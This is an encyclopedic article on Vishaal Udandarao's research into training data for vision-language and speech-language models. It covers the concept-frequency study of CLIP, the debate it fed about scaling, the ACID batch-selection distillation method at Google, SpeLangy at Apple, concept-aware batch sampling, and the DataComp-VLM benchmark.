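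CLIP's success on new combinations of objects depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. For two objects found in 100 and 10,000 pairs, this is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000, so one rare object reduces success on the whole combination. CLIP can generalise to new combinations, but it needs enough examples of each part. The study covered only which objects are present, and Wiedemer and colleagues expect harder cases, such as matching several objects with their properties, to be less predictable.

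*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that CLIP is relatively robust to the extreme imbalance of web data. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that training on 100 billion examples brought little further gain on many common, Western-centred tests. Results on tests of cultural diversity still improved, which the researchers credit to better coverage of rare concepts. They also warn that filtering data for quality can reduce its cultural diversity.

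### Reception and the argument about scaling

The paper soon became part of a wider argument about whether AI would keep improving with more data and computing power. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, wrote about the preprint in *Breaking news* just after its release. He took it as support for his view, held since 1998, that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the space around their training examples. He forecast that the need for data would eventually exceed the supply and that scaling would never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The YouTube channel Computerphile covered the paper in a video titled "Has Generative AI Already Peaked?".

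The paper tested 24 image generators as well as CLIP models, although the evidence on the generators is thinner. Some readers overlooked the generators when they objected online that the results concerned only CLIP, whose weaknesses were already well known. They were right, however, that the paper tested no language models or multimodal models built around them, which are at the centre of the debate about AGI. Udandarao and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked language models' success at factual questions and arithmetic to how often the relevant terms appeared in training. Those studies make a similar pattern in language models plausible, but they did not test whether the models will stop improving.

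Udandarao and his co-authors drew a narrower conclusion than Marcus. They wrote that the key to zero-shot generalisation under large-scale training "remains to be found", and made no forecast about AGI. They proposed several remedies for rare concepts, including giving the model detailed descriptions written by a language model, generating artificial examples and presenting the training data in a better order.

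Udandarao put the same emphasis on data when the computer-vision company Voxel51 interviewed him before the conference. Voxel51's *The NeurIPS 2024 Preshow* (2024), which paraphrases him, says "zero-shot" may be a misnomer because models may be recognising concepts from their training data. Udandarao saw promise in retrieval and in better-balanced datasets. The write-up wrongly says that 50 CLIP models, instead of 40, were tested on "Let It Wag!" It also says that frequency boosts performance exponentially, which is the reverse of the finding. In the talk slides, Udandarao and colleagues advise researchers to "make peace with" the web's long tail and find better ways to choose data and train on it.

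The paper warns that models will work less well for communities with little presence on the web. The paper, the slides and the interview contain no other statement by Udandarao on AI risk, alignment or governance.

By late 2026, AI models had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not strictly refute Marcus, who wrote about AGI and did not say which abilities would count. But anyone who read the 2024 result as a sign that AI was about to stall was wrong. The log-linear trend describes how accuracy on a visual concept varies with how often the concept appears in the training data. It does not imply a limit on what a model can do with reasoning, tools or other kinds of training.

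The inefficiency may well have persisted. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, with little clear improvement in sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given number of examples. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

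Patel says that making models bigger would close little of this gap. He uses a published formula that relates a language model's error to its size and the amount of training data, and calculates that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed to reach the same error only about tenfold.

Patel counts reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and trains on the attempts that succeed, as another way of producing data. This gives developers examples from beyond the web, but the model must already have some chance of finding the right answer, and each skill requires large amounts of material written by human experts. He argues that developers can afford this because they can spread the cost of training a skill once over billions of uses.

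## Choosing training data at Google, at Apple and in open projects, 2024–2026

The concept-frequency paper measured what web training data contain. From June 2024, Udandarao worked on data curation (choosing, filtering, mixing and ordering training data), first in two company internships and then in two projects with researchers from several universities.

### Google: a large model picks the training batches

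Udandarao was a student researcher at Google in Zürich from June to October 2024. He worked on small vision-language models that need little computing power to run, for example on a phone. The usual way to make them is distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". With CLIP-type models, both process the same batch of images and captions, and the student learns to assign every possible image-caption pairing about the same probability as the teacher does.

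In *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) had the large model choose the student's training examples instead. Udandarao and Nikhil Parthasarathy of Google DeepMind were equal first authors, and the paper appeared at CVPR in 2025. Their method, ACID, repeats four steps throughout training:

1. Draw a "super-batch" of 163,840 image-text pairs at random.
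2. Compute each pair's loss for the student and for a "reference", a model that has already finished training and is usually larger. The pair's score is the student's loss minus the reference's loss.
3. Fill a batch of 32,768 pairs in several rounds, favouring high scores. After each round, score the remaining pairs again alongside those already chosen, because in contrastive learning the loss on a pair depends on the rest of the batch.
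4. Train the student on this batch with the ordinary loss.

A pair scores high if it is easy for the reference model but still hard for the student. A photograph with the wrong caption scores low because it is hard for both models, and a pair that is already easy for the student also scores low.

A simpler version of the method, which scores pairs by the reference's loss alone, shows why this selection is a form of distillation. Let p be the probability that the reference assigns to a pair's true caption, and q the probability that the student assigns to it. The student's loss on the pair is −log q. The simpler version picks pairs with a probability proportional to p, so over many batches the student minimises a quantity proportional to

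−Σ p · log q

with the sum running over all pairs in the dataset. Ordinary distillation minimises nearly the same expression, except that it has a term for every caption in the batch and ACID has one only for the true caption. Suppose the reference gives the true caption a probability of 0.9 for one pair and 0.1 for another. The student then trains on the first pair nine times as often, which has the same effect as multiplying its loss by nine. Pairs count most when the reference and the original caption agree, which reduces the influence of errors in either.

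This derivation is for CLIP's original loss, but most of the experiments used the full score and a different loss, from the model SigLIP, so the theory explains the results only approximately.

Earlier researchers had mostly used reference models no larger than the student, the model being trained. They wanted to save computation, and they expected a large reference model to pick examples that a small student could not learn. But if selection is a form of distillation, a larger reference model should help. Udandarao and colleagues tested three student sizes with six reference sizes, and every combination beat random batches. The best reference model was always larger than the student, though increasing its size beyond a certain point brought no further gain. Ordinary distillation helped only when the teacher was much larger than the student.

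ACID beat ordinary distillation for all three student sizes. This comparison is fair, because the researchers used the same large model as reference and as teacher. ACID was more than five points better at matching pictures with captions, but it was worse on four of 27 tests, including telling apart car models and textures. The team therefore combined the two methods as ACED, which applies the distillation loss to the selected batches as well. They compared it with MobileCLIP, the strongest earlier family of small models:

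| Model | Billions of operations per use | ImageNet | Average of 27 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileCLIP-S0 | 3.70 | 67.8% | 63.6% |
| ACED-F0 | 3.30 | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| MobileCLIP-S1 | 7.64 | 72.6% | 67.9% |
| ACED-F1 | 7.14 | 74.9% | 69.7% |
| MobileCLIP-S2 | 10.81 | 74.4% | 69.8% |
| ACED-F2 | 10.29 | 76.9% | 70.9% |

The leads are modest but probably not due to chance. Before choosing the tests, the researchers repeated one training run several times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of scores on individual tests ranged from 0.15 to 12.5 points. They left out seven of the 34 candidate tests so that the average score on the remaining 27 varied by less than 0.15 points.

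The savings apply to running the finished model. Training takes extra computation, because the student must process the whole super-batch to train on a fifth of it. In most of the experiments, the reference model was also trained on WebLI, Google's own image-text dataset, so some of the lead over MobileCLIP may come from the reference model's better training data.

### Apple: preparing speech for language models

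From June to October 2025, Udandarao was a research intern in the Apple Foundation Models team in Seattle. He was the first author of the resulting paper, *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (Udandarao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. He and his colleagues studied models that answer spoken questions. Developers of such models had described their designs in detail but published little about how they prepared the data.

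The team's model has 3.8 billion parameters. One part turns sound into tokens, and the other is an Apple language model already trained on text. The researchers trained the model to predict the next token in sequences that switch between speech and text, so that it learned to continue speech in writing. They tested it on three sets of spoken questions. Each question had four written answers to choose from, so guessing would score 25%.

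They asked three questions about the data, changing one thing at a time.

The team tested how to cut up recordings, starting with over 10 million hours of web audio that software had divided by speaker and transcribed. The usual practice was to merge consecutive passages by the same speaker, which gave chunks averaging 19.2 seconds. Leaving the passages unmerged reduced the average to 5.2 seconds and raised accuracy from 37.6% to 40.7%.

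To test whether artificial speech could fill the gaps in web audio, the team made two datasets from web pages on knowledge-rich sites. For Krist, a language model extracted and lightly rewrote the text, and a speech generator read it aloud in five accents, producing 4.6 million hours. For Quest, the team collected questions from the same pages and had GPT-4o write the answers, producing 0.9 million hours. Adding Krist to the web audio raised accuracy by 0.8 points, while adding Quest raised it by 7.2 points, to 47.9%. Adding both gave only 42.1% or 41.4%, depending on the proportions. The team could not say which mixture would be best and left that to later work.

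Each chunk of a training sequence was available as both speech and text. In earlier runs, the training program chose one at random for each chunk, which gives an average of five switches in a sequence of 11 chunks. Alternating at every chunk increased this to ten switches and raised accuracy from 41.4% to 42.4%, but scores on two text benchmarks fell by half a point.

The finished model, SpeLangy, scored 51.8%. Kimi-Audio, with 10.5 billion parameters, scored 41.6%, and two 8.4-billion-parameter models from the Qwen family scored 40.7% and 42.0%. Of two models further trained as assistants, Voxtral-mini scored 51.2% and GLM-4-Voice, with 9.9 billion parameters, beat SpeLangy with 53.4%.

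Udandarao and colleagues present SpeLangy as the product of their data choices, but it also depended on a change in the training objective. They stopped training the model to predict speech tokens, so that it still took in speech but learned to produce only text. Other developers had already used this technique. The paper's results make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Data | Trained to predict speech and text | Trained to predict text only |
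|---|---|---|
| Web audio in long chunks | 37.6% | 42.5% |
| With all three data changes | 42.4% | 51.8% |

Either change alone adds about five points, which leaves the model roughly level with its larger rivals. Together they add 14 points and give it a 10-point lead over Kimi-Audio. The rivals started from different language models, so comparing them with this model is weaker evidence about data than the team's own controlled experiments. The final recipe contained both Krist and Quest, although Quest alone had done better in the earlier test, so a different mixture might have raised the score further.

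The researchers offered two explanations for why the data changes helped. The first is that the changes brought the model's handling of speech closer to its handling of text, a gap similar to the modality gap in Udandarao's master's thesis. They gave the model the same questions in both forms and measured the difference between its predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which he had also used in SuS-X. The average fell from 3.20 with long chunks to 2.21 with short ones, and to 1.47 when artificial speech was added. The second explanation is that the artificial speech broadened the range of topics. The web audio came largely from podcasts, interviews and talk shows, and was mostly about subjects such as entertainment, sport and religion. The artificial speech added science, health, education and finance, which the test questions also cover.

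The team checked whether the artificial data contained the test questions, which could have explained the gains. It searched for runs of six or more matching tokens and found them for 7.7% of questions in one test and 2.5% and 0.4% in the others. Removing those questions changed accuracy by about two points at most, far less than Quest's 19-point gain on the test with the most matches. The search found almost no matches in Quest itself.

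The gains also remained after later training. The team trained three versions of the model into assistants on the same additional data and had GPT-4o mini compare their written answers with those of another Apple model. The version pretrained on long chunks won 42.6% of the comparisons, the one with short chunks 44.3%, and the one with short chunks and Quest 47.4%.

### Choosing batches by concept

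Google has not released code for ACID, and its choices are hard to interpret because it selects pairs by the difference between two losses. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public alternative that selects pictures by the concepts they show. Adhiraj Ghosh was the first author, and Udandarao, Thao Nguyen and Matteo Farina were equal contributors.

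The method requires a list of the concepts in every training picture. The researchers began with the 4,029 concepts from the 2024 paper and added categories from three other sources to reach 19,261. They drew 128 million image-text pairs from DataComp, a public collection for experiments on CLIP training data, and tagged them with RAM++, as in the earlier paper. They then used a second model to locate each tagged object, which removed many false tags and left 12,253 concepts. A third model used the tags to write a new caption for each picture.

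During training, the program draws 20,480 pairs at random and keeps 4,096 of them. Developers can change the selection rule to suit the task, and the researchers tried two. For classification, the rule favours variety. It gives each picture the average, over the concepts it contains, of

(t − n)/t + 1/F

where t is the most times the concept should appear in the batch, n is how often it appears there so far, and F is how often it appears among the 20,480 candidates. Suppose that t is 10. If the batch already has eight dogs and there are 400 among the candidates, a picture of a dog scores 0.2 + 0.0025 = 0.2025. If it has no eggnog yet and there are 20 pictures of it, one of those scores 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 and goes in first. The program adds the highest-scoring picture, updates the counts and repeats. Once a concept reaches its limit, it accepts no more pictures of that concept.

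The second rule is for retrieval, where captions often describe scenes with several objects, so it keeps the pictures with the most concepts. On two retrieval tests, this raised a CLIP model's average score from 12.9% to 16.4% with the original web captions, and from 32.6% to 41.6% with the new ones.

For classification, the researchers compared random and varied batches on three versions of the data. The test of rare concepts is "Let It Wag!", from the 2024 paper:

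| Training data for CLIP | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, varied | "Let It Wag!", random | "Let It Wag!", varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web captions | 17.3% | 21.9% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| New captions | 21.7% | 26.7% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Web captions, best-matching 30% of pairs | 27.3% | 30.1% | 10.7% | 12.7% |

Varied batches helped every time. They also beat MetaCLIP, an existing method that balances concepts once, before training. The researchers' version of MetaCLIP reached 18.2% on ImageNet with web captions.

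Filtering out pairs whose picture and caption match poorly helped more than varying the batches, even on rare concepts. Filtering added 5.6 points on "Let It Wag!", compared with 2.4 for varied batches. Balancing concepts is therefore better used alongside filtering than instead of it. With web captions, balancing also widened the gap between the tests of common and rare concepts from 12.2 to 14.4 points, although accuracy on rare concepts rose proportionally more.

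All these scores are low because each model trained on only 128 million examples, about 1% as many as OpenAI's original CLIP models. In a run ten times longer, varied batches needed about a third as many training steps as random ones to reach the same ImageNet accuracy. The advantage shrank slightly later in the run, when the selected pictures had been repeated many times. Ghosh and colleagues have not tried the method at the scale of leading models. Tagging the pictures is expensive, though developers can reuse the tags.

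### DataComp-VLM

Filtering mattered less for models that combine images with a full language model and can answer questions about the images. *DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for comparing ways of choosing such models' training data. Udandarao is the second of 36 authors, who include Bethge, Prabhu, Roth, Dziadzio and Ghosh, as well as Parthasarathy and others from the Google project. The preprint came out in June 2026 and was revised in August.

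The team gathered 160 datasets containing 6 trillion tokens of four kinds: images with captions, documents that mix pictures and text, plain text, and instruction data (requests paired with suitable answers). Participants decide how to filter, mix, format and sample this material. The benchmark fixes the model size, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the amount of training, from 6.25 to 200 billion tokens. Even the longest training run covers only about 3% of the collection, so participants must be selective. Up to 52 tests in nine subject areas then measure the trained model's performance.

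In the team's experiments, the proportions of the four kinds of data mattered more than filtering out poor examples. Mixtures with a large share of instruction data did better than mixtures dominated by captions, and their lead widened in larger runs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of the team's best mixture scored 63.6% on a core set of 33 tasks, 5.4 points more than with FineVision, the best earlier public dataset of this kind.

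Instruction data's advantage may come partly from resembling the tests, many of which consist of questions. Quest had a similar advantage at Apple, where Udandarao and colleagues suspected that its question-and-answer format helped the model adapt to spoken questions. If so, the best mixture would depend on which tasks the developers care about, as did the choice between the two rules for selecting CLIP batches.

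The team received 82,500 node hours on the Leonardo supercomputer for December 2025 to June 2026, according to *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*, a project record from EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing programme. A node hour is one hour on one of the machine's linked computers. The plan was for models of up to 4 billion parameters, half the size of the largest in the published benchmark. The team also wanted to learn whether the benefits of better data last through later stages of training, as they had in the speech experiments.

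### Position in 2026

In April 2026, Udandarao was still a final-year PhD student, about six months after the end date on his ELLIS profile. On his homepage, he said he was looking for an industry job and invited messages about pretraining openings. In July 2026, the Tübingen lab's page for Roth and colleagues' continual-pretraining guide still listed him as a PhD candidate. Such pages are often out of date, and it is unclear whether he has since finished the PhD or started a job.
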